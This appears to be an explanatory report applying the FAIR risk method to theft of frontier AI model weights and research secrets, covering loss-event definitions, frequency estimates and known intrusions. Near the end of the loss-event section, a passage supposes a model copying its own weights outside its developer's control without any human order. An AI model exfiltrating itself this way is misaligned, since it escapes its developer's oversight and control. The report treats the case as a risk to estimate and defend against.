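# Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) applied to theft of frontier AI model weights

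## FAIR and what an AI developer has to protect

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating what an organisation stands to lose from events such as data theft, fraud or system failure. The analyst estimates how often a given kind of loss will happen and how much money each occurrence will cost, and breaks either question into smaller ones if it is too hard to answer directly. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, maintains a standard version called Open FAIR. Its usual examples are lost laptops and leaked customer records. A developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, has a more unusual asset to protect, because model weights are files that are very expensive to produce and that a thief can copy without removing the originals.

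### Weights and research secrets

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given the necessary hardware and software.

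Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model's abilities without doing the research or paying most of the development cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people running stolen weights would also face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. The report's list of likely thieves ranges from amateur hackers to nation-states.

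The value of stolen weights is limited because a thief still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training and instead use a hundred times more to run each model. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which had been falling about fourfold a year for a model of fixed ability, and would face much higher running costs to operate at the scale of a leading service. This fall in value depends on training compute having levelled off, but a thief would have running costs either way, and these probably burden a criminal gang more than a state with its own data centres.

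Research secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, sorts them by when developers use them: before and during training (new model designs, ways of cleaning data), after training, and when the finished model is running. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but research secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to leak in a casual conversation.

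Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen research secret can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An outsider who had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models. The two assets overlap a little, since access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

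### From one security chief's notes to a standard

Kutler's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk* dates the start of FAIR to 2001, when Jack Jones was chief information security officer at the American insurer Nationwide. In an interview for *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), published by the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, Jones recalls that it began when an executive asked him how much risk, in money, the security budget would remove. He had no answer, so he looked up "risk" in a dictionary and found a definition that fitted, "exposure to loss". He took exposure to mean the frequency of bad events and loss to mean their magnitude, then kept asking what drove each of them.

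Risk Management Insight, the firm where Jones worked with Alex Hutton, published an introduction to the method in November 2006. People from The Open Group suggested turning it into an open standard, and the first result was The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy* (2009), which defined the factors. O-RA, a companion standard on how to carry out an analysis, followed in October 2013. Linford admits in *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* that the two documents had discrepancies and a good deal of repetition. A 2020 revision made them consistent and laid out the procedure in five stages.

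Lightly corrected editions, O-RT 3.0.1 for the taxonomy and O-RA 2.0.1 for the analysis, came out in November 2021. O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1 followed in May 2025. Linford and Brouch, who announced them for The Open Group, write that the new editions only reflect a new governance function in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework and make small edits for consistency. Quotations here follow the 2021 text. The FAIR Institute keeps its own parallel version. Its *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) has the same structure but uses "susceptibility" where Open FAIR usually uses "vulnerability".

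### The definition and the factor tree

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Open FAIR counts only losses to the primary stakeholder, the party that owns or is accountable for the asset, which for model weights is the developer. Harm to anyone else counts only if it causes the developer a loss. The word "probable" matters because almost anything is possible, and knowing only that a foreign state could steal a model does not help a company decide how much to spend on preventing it.

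The definition splits into two branches, and each branch splits again:

- Loss event frequency (LEF): how often attacks succeed in a period, or the probability of a success if it can happen only once.
  - Threat event frequency (TEF): how often attackers act against the asset in a period, successfully or not.
    - Contact frequency: how often an attacker comes into physical or network contact with the asset.
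    - Probability of action: the chance that an attacker in contact goes on to attack.
  - Vulnerability: the probability that an attack becomes a loss (in FAIR the word does not mean a software flaw).
    - Threat capability: the force an attacker can apply, as a percentile of all attackers.
    - Resistance strength: the percentile of attackers that the defences can withstand.
- Loss magnitude: the money that the primary stakeholder loses in one loss event.
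  - Primary loss: the direct cost of the event.
  - Secondary loss: the cost of other people's reactions to it.
    - Secondary loss event frequency: despite its name, the probability that such reactions follow.
    - Secondary loss magnitude: what those reactions cost.

The frequency branch multiplies its factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of attackers comes into contact with the servers holding the weights 20 times a year, acts on a quarter of those occasions and succeeds in one attempt out of 50. Then TEF is 20 × 0.25 = 5 attempts a year, and LEF is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, or one theft a decade. An analyst with no record of successes and failures can derive vulnerability as the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength. In the magnitude branch, the different kinds of cost are added together.

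### The five stages of an analysis

An analysis under The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* starts with the loss scenario, a one-sentence account of who loses what, to whom and how. For an AI developer, the scenario might be that a state intelligence service copies the newest model's weights from the company's servers, and the company discovers the copying, pays to respond to it and loses business when customers and regulators react. The scenario includes the discovery because Open FAIR counts a loss only once the stakeholder has observed it. The Open Group warns against combining different kinds of asset in one scenario. Its example is a laptop stolen from a car, where the machine and the data on it need separate analyses. It also advises against combining attackers of very different ability. Under this advice, a developer would analyze the theft of weights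 separately from the theft of research secrets, and attacks by states separately from attacks by criminal gangs.

In the second stage, the analyst estimates loss event frequency, working from the top of the tree down. A company that loses laptops every year can estimate the frequency from its own records and stop there. Without such records, the analyst estimates threat event frequency and vulnerability, and breaks these down further only where the evidence is better, since doing so without better evidence can replace one guess with four.

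In the third stage, the analyst estimates loss magnitude by adding up primary and secondary losses across six forms, which range from response costs to lost competitive advantage. The fourth stage combines frequency and magnitude into a range of possible yearly losses. A decision-maker may want the average or a threshold, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing more than $1 million. The Open Group also provides two warning labels for results that look better than they are. A low risk is "fragile" if it depends on a single control, and "unstable" if it is low only because few attackers are trying. If a developer has weak defences but has faced no serious attackers so far, its risk would be labelled "unstable".

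In the last stage, the analyst evaluates controls, FAIR's word for anything that reduces the frequency or size of loss. The analyst changes the factor that a proposed control would affect and recalculates the risk. Giving fewer employees access to the weights lowers contact frequency. Visible logging may lower the probability of action, but only among attackers who know about it. Stronger authentication raises resistance strength, and a rehearsed incident response reduces loss magnitude. The analyst can then compare the change in estimated loss with the control's price, which is roughly what the executive at Nationwide had asked for.

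### Estimating what nobody has measured

Every input to this procedure is a range. The Open Group asks for a minimum and a maximum that have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. A narrower range looks more rigorous but misses the true value more often, while a very wide one nearly always contains it but is too vague to be useful.

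The standard's example is the number of plays attributed to William Shakespeare. Someone who has acted in a few of them might say 20 to 40 straight away. Someone who knows only a little about Elizabethan theatre can split the question into parts, as FAIR splits risk, and guess that Shakespeare worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year. Multiplying the two low figures, then the two high ones, gives a range of 10 to 90 plays.

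People tend to make such ranges too narrow. To correct for this, The Open Group recommends a test, borrowed from the writer Douglas Hubbard, in which the estimator imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true number of plays lies inside the range. The other pays $1,000 if a spinning wheel, nine-tenths black and one-tenth red, stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. When neither bet looks better, the estimator is about 90% sure of the range. Practice of this kind, called calibration, improves people's judgement of how much they know but does not add to their knowledge of the subject.

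The analyst then estimates which values in the range are more likely. The most likely value is the peak, perhaps two plays a year. The choice of distribution determines how sharp the peak is and how far the tails extend. A uniform distribution treats every value as equally likely, so it suits an analyst who knows only the two ends of the range. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, which suits costs that are usually modest but occasionally enormous. A Poisson distribution can suit counts of attacks. The Open Group does not prescribe any of these distributions.

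Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. A computer draws a random working life and a random rate of writing, multiplies them, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. If both ranges are uniform, the average is 40 plays and about nine results in ten lie between 17 and 72. That is much narrower than 10 to 90, because a draw near the bottom of both ranges, or near the top of both, is rare. This narrowing assumes that the two quantities vary independently. If the playwrights with the longest working lives also wrote fastest, extreme results would be more common. A FAIR calculation works the same way, with frequencies and dollars in place of years and plays, and the Open Group assumes that the FAIR factors are independent.

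### What FAIR was meant to replace

Many security teams rate risks as high, medium or low, or as red, amber or green, often by scoring likelihood and impact from one to five and multiplying the scores. The Open Group objects that "severe" means different things to different people, and that the multiplication is meaningless because a five is not five times as bad as a one. Categories also represent uncertainty poorly. If one category covers probabilities of 1 to 20% and the next covers 21 to 40%, an estimate of 15 to 35% doesn't fit within either.

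A FAIR analysis can still end by giving each risk a label from a scale that management has approved. On The Open Group's sample scale, "severe" starts at $10 million of average yearly loss. A hypothetical 3% yearly chance of losing $500 million averages $15 million a year, so it would be labelled "severe", as would a risk a hundred times larger. For assets as expensive as frontier models, the label therefore gives very little information about the size of the risk.

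Jones told the FAIR Institute that after the Nationwide team learned the method, its number of "high risk" issues fell by a factor of ten and executives stopped thinking the team was raising false alarms. This is the inventor's recollection of one team. It is evidence that the team got better at sorting risks, which is useful, but it does not establish that the forecasts were accurate. Linford and Brouch report more than 1,700 certified analysts, which likewise shows the method's popularity rather than its accuracy.

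Critics quoted in *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks' use of FAIR, call the results guesswork. The Open Group partly agrees, saying that when events are rare, data cannot support the estimates well under any method, although a long period without events is some evidence. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) credits FAIR with a real advance in replacing single scores with distributions, but objects that the model leaves out anything that nobody can express in money. This is true of Open FAIR, but the FAIR Institute allows other measures, such as the probability that a mission fails.

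### FAIR analyses of AI so far

Nobody appears to have published a full FAIR analysis of the theft of model weights. The nearest work concerns companies that use AI. In *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, Lebo lists five sources of risk from generative AI, one of which is a company building its own foundation model. But the sample result in the FAIR Institute's summary of the playbook is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive company information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) recommends FAIR for false model outputs and for attacks that trick a model, and treats regulators' fines as secondary losses. In the security literature, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify what the theft of a research secret would cost.

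The gap is partly a lack of data. Jones considers losses the best-documented part of cyber risk, because criminals cause new ones every day. Weight theft has almost no such record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. An analyst therefore has to build an estimate from the standard and from separate evidence about attackers, defences and costs, and label any unsupported number as illustrative.

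## What counts as a loss event when weights are copied

A FAIR analysis counts loss events, so the analyst must define the term before estimating anything. In O-RA, The Open Group asks the analyst to first name the primary stakeholder, the asset, the threat community (attackers who share motives, resources and methods), the threat event and the loss event. For weights, the asset is the file that holds one version of one model. A competitor that trains a model on the outputs of the developer's model never obtains that file, so that practice needs a different analysis. The loss event is harder to define, because the developer may never notice that someone copied the file.

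### Three scenarios for one developer

The state theft described earlier is one of three scenarios that a frontier developer might write:

- A state intelligence service copies the newest model's weights, and the developer discovers this, pays to respond and loses business.
- An employee takes the unpublished method for training the next model to a rival company, and the developer discovers this, pays for an investigation and legal action, loses some of its technical advantage and may find investors harder to convince.
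- A criminal group copies the weights and threatens to publish them unless the developer pays, and the developer bears the cost of its response, perhaps pays a ransom, and may face fines and lawsuits if the weights appear online.

Besides separating attackers by ability, the Open Group recommends separate analyses for groups that reach the asset by different routes or attack at very different rates. The attackers here differ in all these ways. The employee already has a login but few other resources, while the criminal group has to break in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless follow RAND's earlier report on weights and put insiders and criminal groups in the same class, because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for planning a security budget, but estimating frequency requires separating them. If a state bribes an employee, the attempt belongs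 in the state scenario, with the employee as the route to the asset, because the state supplies the money and patience.

O-RA also suggests profiling each threat community, including its motive, sponsorship, tolerance of personal risk and how visible the attackers want to be. Visibility matters a great deal for weight theft because an extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to collect payment, whereas an intelligence service usually gains by keeping it secret.

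A small change in the facts can require a separate scenario. If the criminals also locked the developer out of its own copies, the developer would lose access as well as secrecy, and The Open Group advises against combining the two because their costs are so different. An employee who accidentally reveals a training method in conversation is not a thief, so that leak also needs its own estimate. The list of scenarios could grow indefinitely, but the standard's advice is to analyse only the probable ones, not every possible one.

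### Research secrets as a separate asset

RAND's term for research secrets is "algorithmic insights", from which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw data and anything already public. Their three categories, which follow the stages at which developers use a secret, also affect who could exploit a theft:

- A thief generally needs a large training budget to benefit from secrets used before or during training.
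- Secrets used after training are usually cheap to apply, so a small team could use one on a publicly available model.
- Secrets used when the finished model is running are most valuable to someone who already has a good model.

The categories help an analyst judge which scenarios are probable, but they don't rule any attacker out, because a thief who cannot use a secret may still sell it to someone who can.

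The same secret often exists in several forms. A training recipe, for example, may be in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. In FAIR terms, the recipe is the asset, and the code, document and people are different routes by which an attacker could reach it. Treating each form as a separate asset risks counting the loss of one recipe three times.

Research secrets can also leak in part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose training team has a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed for training. A researcher on the data team asks how the recipe depends on the choice of training data. If the company has no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and an attacker who takes over any of their accounts gets the recipe. If the company divides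 its research into formal compartments, the researcher receives only a summary of how the data affects efficiency, and an attacker who then takes over the data team's systems gets only that summary.

Weights mostly don't divide this way, because a thief with half of the file does not have half of a working model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. A partial copy could still reveal something about the model's design, so an analyst might record both a failed theft of weights and a small loss of research secrets from the same incident.

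For weights, the analyst can ask whether a usable copy got out. For research secrets, the analyst has to choose how much must leak before it counts as a loss event. Counting every careless remark makes loss events frequent but individually minor, while counting only complete recipes makes them rare and costly. Either definition works as long as the frequency and the cost per event are both based on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten fragments leak each year and a complete recipe is worth $100 million. Multiplying these gives a yearly loss of $1 billion, which is meaningless because it values each fragment as a complete recipe.

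Rivals can also discover secrets independently. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a product's behaviour, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The developer then loses its advantage just as it would after a theft, but there is no loss event because nobody has breached anything. The developer may be unable to tell independent discovery from theft.

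### The rule that someone must observe the loss

O-RT gives two incompatible answers on when copying becomes a loss event. Its glossary defines a loss event as an attacker's action that successfully breaches or impairs an asset, so the copying would count as soon as it was complete. In a later note, The Open Group classifies undetected intrusions as threat events, which become loss events only when someone detects them. O-RA has the same rule about detection.

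Suppose a state copies the newest weights in January and uses the model for two years without the developer noticing. Under the rule, the developer's loss event frequency is zero in both years. Even an analyst who had foreseen the whole operation, including its secrecy, would have had to forecast zero. If the developer learns of the theft in the third year, the loss event falls in that year, when the model may already be obsolete.

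Under the rule, the two methods of calculating vulnerability, the probability that an attack becomes a loss, can also give different results. According to The Open Group, dividing loss events by threat events gives the same result as comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences. The silent theft counts as one threat event and no loss event, so the division gives a vulnerability of zero. But the state overcame the defences, so the comparison gives 100%. The two methods agree only if the developer notices every successful attack.

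O-RT says elsewhere that a stolen trade secret is "lost immediately", although the effects take a long time to appear and may never do so. Saying that secrecy is lost at once and money later would not fully reconcile this with the rule, because a developer can lose money before it discovers the theft. If a rival wins customers by running the stolen model, the developer may blame ordinary competition for its falling sales.

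The Open Group expects that damage from secrets reaching a competitor will probably become apparent, though rather late. This is plausible for a company, which has to sell something its victim can examine. But an intelligence agency that uses a stolen model to sort intercepted messages has no product that would reveal the theft.

There is still a good case for the rule. The Open Group argues that a company can respond to a loss and put a value on it only after observing it. Investigations and legal fees begin with discovery, and regulators and customers cannot react to something they have not heard about. Many intrusions also cause no loss. An attacker who gains a foothold in a network but never uses it has taken nothing, so counting every foothold as a loss would exaggerate the risk. Analysts can also check their forecasts against observed losses, but not against thefts that stay secret.

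These arguments are convincing for stolen payment cards, where fraudulent charges tend to expose the theft. They are much weaker for weights, because the rule gives the lowest frequency to the attackers who are best at hiding.

### Counting the copying and estimating discovery separately

A better definition is that a loss event occurs when a usable copy of the weights reaches a place the developer neither controls nor has approved. The analyst then estimates separately how likely the developer is to discover the copying, and how soon. The scenario for the state becomes "A state intelligence service copies a usable set of the newest model's weights to its own servers, whether or not the developer finds out."

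This agrees with the O-RT glossary but not with the note, so an analyst who adopts it should say that it departs from Open FAIR. It fits more easily with the FAIR Institute's version of the model, which defines loss event frequency as how often an attacker's actions harm an asset. In that version, the analyst must specify the kind of harm but need not show that anyone observed it. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) also lists detection of loss events separately from prevention and response.

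The choice of definition can reverse the apparent effect of a security measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that someone copies the weights in the coming year, and that the developer would discover 30% of such thefts before the year ends. An analyst who counts only discovered thefts would report a 3% chance of a loss event, while one who counts every theft would report 10%.

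If the developer now buys better monitoring that raises the discovery rate to 60% but prevents no thefts, the observed figure doubles to 6%. The company appears less safe after the purchase, and it could appear safer by switching off its logs. The Open Group has no separate category for detective controls, on the grounds that monitoring can deter attackers, help staff interrupt an attack or limit the damage afterwards. Monitoring does have those benefits, but under the rule it also adds previously hidden thefts to the loss count. If the analyst counts copies instead, the frequency stays at 10%, and any benefit from faster discovery appears as a smaller loss.

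Separating the copying from its discovery also helps the analyst estimate costs. Once the weights are copied, the developer can lose business to a rival running the stolen model, even if it never learns why. Investigation costs and fines arise only after discovery, so the analyst also has to multiply them by the probability of discovery.

A theft discovered this year may have happened in an earlier year, too early for this year's improvements in defences to prevent it. The analyst therefore also needs to estimate the probability that somebody already has the weights.

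This approach makes the estimate of the chance of discovery explicit, but the estimate is still hard to make. A developer could hire testers to copy harmless dummy files and record how often its staff notice, since The Open Group says that some penetration tests show how well an organisation identifies attacks. A state may be much harder to detect than the testers, so the result is better treated as an upper limit on the chance of catching a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe marking each copy of a sensitive document so that investigators can trace a leak to the copy's recipient. Such marks help only if the document surfaces, so they would be more useful against someone who publishes or sells research secrets than against a state that keeps them to itself.

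### Stating a one-off theft as a probability

The first theft of a particular model's weights can happen only once, so its loss event frequency is a probability, such as 10% over the next year. The Open Group states the probability for a set period because almost any event will happen given enough time. A constant 5% chance each year is about a 10% chance over two years and 40% over ten.

The FAIR Institute treats one event in 20 years as equivalent to a 5% chance in the next 12 months. This is a close approximation for rare events. If thefts happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*r*). A rate of 0.05 gives 4.9%, and the earlier illustrative rate of 0.1, or one theft a decade, gives 9.5%. The difference between the rate and the probability grows at higher rates, and an average of two thefts a year gives an 86% chance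 of at least one.

### Hard cases

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from an earlier stage of training or an earlier release. Its theft is a loss event, but for a different asset from the newest model, so the analyst has to value it separately. Under the O-RT definition, an asset is something that loses value or creates a liability for its owner when breached. The weights of an old model that the developer has already published would meet neither condition. Age alone is a poor guide to the size of the loss. A checkpoint from a week before release might be worth almost as much as the finished model, and one from before the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could create a greater liability.

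If a thief takes encrypted weights without the key, the incident remains a threat event, because the thief cannot run the model and so has no usable copy. O-RT might suggest otherwise, since it includes merely "having" data among the things an attacker may do after a breach. The incident becomes a loss event if the thief later obtains the key or breaks the encryption. The developer cannot prevent this by changing the key on its own servers, because the old key still opens the thief's copy. The observed-loss rule would oddly count the theft of an unreadable file as a loss event if the developer discovers it and pays to investigate, but not the theft of readable weights that the developer fails to notice.

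Whether a second theft of the same weights counts as a new loss event depends on who commits it. If the same state copies the same file again, it gains almost nothing. If a criminal group takes weights that a state already holds, the group gains a model it did not have and may publish it. The analyst can therefore count only the first theft by each threat community. For example, if a state has an invented 10% chance of success and a criminal group 5%, and the two act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.5%. Expected losses are harder to combine, because the first theft may already have destroyed much of the advantage that a second would threaten. Multiplying the number of thefts by the loss from a first theft would then overstate the total. When the developer releases a new model, its weights are a new asset and the count starts again.

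The last case is a model that copies its own weights out. The Open Group says that threat agents can be artificially intelligent, but its example is malicious programs, which it describes as extensions of the people who created them. That description fits if a person orders the model to copy the weights, since the person is then the threat agent and the model is a tool, but it fits poorly if the model acts without such an order, because the model's creator is the developer, which is also the victim. The standard's general definition covers both situations, because it includes any person, object or substance that can act against an asset and cause harm.

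Under the definition proposed above, a model that copies its own weights causes a loss event if a usable copy reaches a place outside the developer's control, even if no human thief is involved. A copy that stays on the developer's own approved servers does not count. This kind of copying needs its own scenario, because an analyst can't estimate how often a model would act from how often spies and criminals attack. Under the standard, the analyst would label the event malicious if the model intended harm and an error or failure if it did not, but can count the copy without settling whether a model can intend harm.

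## How often attackers try, and what the record of thefts shows

The Open Group accepts four reasons for not estimating loss event frequency directly: nobody has recorded past losses, the controls have changed, there is better evidence about attempts than about losses, or the analysis is meant to compare controls. At least the first applies to model weights. A direct estimate is still worth trying, because it shows how much a developer can learn from a record with no thefts.

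### Estimating from an empty record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. News reports from 2026 describe several intrusions at AI companies, but none of those discussed below is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The lack of a confirmed case rules out very high rates of theft, which would probably have produced a known case by now, but it doesn't mean that the rate is zero.

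The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the theft rate when no thefts have been seen. If thefts are independent and occur at a constant yearly rate *r*, as assumed earlier, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3 and lower at any higher rate, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

If five companies had each held frontier weights for three years without a theft, that would make 15 developer-years, and the upper bound would be 3/15 = 0.2 thefts per developer per year, or one every five years. The 15 is illustrative, because the true figure depends on which companies and models count as frontier.

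The calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a quarter would be detected and made public, the bound of 0.2 applies to the known thefts alone, and the true rate could be four times as high:

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound, thefts per developer per year | Chance of at least one theft in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 33% |
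| 25% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 86% |

A developer's own analyst has a small advantage here, because the company may know of thefts it never announced. But three years of records from one company provide only three developer-years, which gives an upper bound of one theft a year even if its staff would notice every theft.

An upper bound is also a poor best guess. If an analyst started by treating every rate as equally likely, 15 developer-years without a known theft would give a 90% range of about 0.003 to 0.2 thefts a year, with the top almost 60 times the bottom. In the Open Group's terms, the estimate may well be accurate but is not "usefully precise", since a developer would make very different decisions at the two ends. More years without a known theft would narrow the range slowly. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 such developer-years, or 1,200 if only a quarter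 of thefts became public.

The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. Frontier models have become much more capable since 2023, so thieves have more reason to steal them. If only the latest five of the 15 developer-years resemble present conditions, the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Allowing for undetected thefts would raise it further.

Direct estimates work much better for common incidents. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, trained a statistical model on 12 weeks of security data from about 111,000 machines at 23 organisations to predict which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week. Given one machine that was involved in an incident and one that was not, the model ranked the first as more likely about 90% of the time. Only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident, but that was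 still more than a thousand examples. There is no confirmed public example of frontier weight theft. A developer could use a model like this one to estimate how often intruders get into its ordinary machines, but it would still have to estimate how often such an intrusion reaches the weights.

### Known thefts and intrusions

Thefts of research secrets are better documented. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He was arrested in March 2024.

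A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

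A FAIR analyst who relied on the January verdict would have recorded Ding's case as a theft on behalf of a state. After the August ruling, the case fits better in the scenario of an employee acting for private gain. With so few cases, moving one between threat communities can greatly change the estimates for both.

The dates also show that a recent year with no known thefts may later turn out to have had one. Ding was arrested about 22 months after his first upload, so someone counting publicly known thefts at the end of 2023 would have missed him.

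Another case was also slow to become public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, so outsiders learned of it more than a year after it happened.

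If these were the only two thefts of research secrets in the same 15 illustrative developer-years, the same method would give a 90% range of about 0.05 to 0.4 thefts per developer per year. That range is still wide, but its top is about eight times its bottom, down from almost 60 times. The estimate also covers only thefts that became public, and it combines a theft by an employee with one by an outside hacker, which O-RA would put in separate scenarios. It gives equal weight to two thousand pages of files and an unknown quantity of forum discussion, so it should count only leaks that meet the minimum size the analyst chose when defining the loss event.

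Intrusions that took neither weights nor research secrets can still show what attackers are able to reach. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to other businesses. In the first, a financially motivated criminal group stole billing information and credentials that give people and programs access to accounts. In the second, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. They then used that access to reach the machines, run their own program on them, and obtain datasets and other AI-related data.

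A November incident came closer to the weights themselves. According to *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), an intruder at the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect replaced a model the company was running for customers with a copy without its safety refusals. The original weights were already public. But an intruder who can replace the weights on a server can probably read them too, so the same access at a company with private weights might have led to a theft.

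These incidents are evidence that attackers sometimes reach the machines AI companies use to develop and run models. They do not establish how often this happens at frontier developers, which may have stronger defences and certainly have more tempting models.

### Contact with the weights

When the direct estimate is too wide to use, the analyst steps down to threat event frequency and may split that into contact frequency and probability of action. In O-RT, The Open Group distinguishes three types of contact:

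- Random contact happens when an attacker stumbles on the asset, for example while scanning the internet for badly configured servers.
- Regular contact results from the attacker's routine, as with an engineer who logs in to the training cluster every day.
- Intentional contact happens when the attacker seeks out a particular target.

Random contact with frontier weights should be rare, because developers do not normally leave them on machines open to the internet. But a criminal group might come across a developer's password in a large batch of stolen ones and then begin a deliberate attack.

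Employees have contact with the weights so often that counting each contact is awkward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 employees can reach the weights and each does so on 200 days a year, which makes 100,000 contacts. If one of them attempts a theft every 20 years, the probability of action is one in two million per contact, which nobody can sensibly judge. It is easier to count a year of access by one employee as a single contact. The probability of action is then one in 10,000 per employee per year, and the threat event frequency is still 0.05 per year. This unit also helps the company decide how many employees should have access. Removing access from half of them would halve the expected number of attempts, if those who lose access are as likely to steal as those who keep it.

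A state that keeps up constant pressure may probe the company's public website every day, email its staff and approach its researchers at conferences. If the analyst counts each of these as a contact, the frequency depends mostly on how finely the analyst divides up continuous activity. The same team could double its probes without making the state twice as dangerous.

The analyst could instead apply O-RT's definition strictly and count only connections to the asset, the machines that hold the weights. The attacker then makes contact only after getting past the outer defences. This agrees with O-RA, which classes firewalls among the controls that reduce contact, but vulnerability then has to cover only the defences that remain between the attacker and a usable copy. An analyst who reduces both contact frequency and vulnerability because of the same firewall has counted it twice.

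The Open Group allows analysts to skip contact frequency and estimate threat event frequency directly. This is usually the better choice for a persistent state, because the estimate depends mainly on whether the state is running an operation against this developer during the year, and counting the connections it makes adds little.

### Counting attempts

If a group sends a thousand phishing emails to a developer's staff, an analyst can count one threat event or a thousand, as long as the vulnerability estimate uses the same unit.

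Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group runs one such campaign a year and that each email has a one in 100,000 chance of eventually leading to the theft of the weights. Counting emails gives 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 thefts a year. Counting campaigns gives the same answer, because the campaign has about a 1% chance of success and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The estimate goes wrong when the number of attempts and the chance of success use different units. Multiplying a thousand emails a year, counted from the company's mail logs, by an expert's 1% chance of success for a whole campaign gives ten thefts a year. Multiplying one campaign a year by the chance of success for a single email gives one theft every 100,000 years. These two wrong answers differ by a factor of a million, although each input is correct for its own unit.

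For weight theft, it is better to count campaigns than individual emails. Emails in the same campaign share an author and face the same filters, so if the first one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Treating a thousand such emails as independent attempts would exaggerate the attacker's chances. Once one email succeeds, the rest also add little. A threat event can therefore be defined as one group's sustained effort, within the year, to obtain one developer's weights.

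This definition takes judgment to apply, because security software records emails, logins and blocked connections, and someone has to decide which belong to the same campaign. That can be difficult if two states use similar tools or one state uses several teams. An analyst who is unsure whether there were two campaigns or five can give a range. Unsuccessful campaigns that nobody noticed are also missing from the logs, so the observed number is more likely to be too low than too high.

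### Why an attacker would act

O-RT lists three drivers of the probability of action: the value the attacker expects from the asset, the effort the attack seems to require and the risk of being caught. O-RA treats the decision as a comparison of benefits and drawbacks as the attacker sees them. A developer's strong encryption therefore does not deter a group that does not know about it, although it may still defeat the attack.

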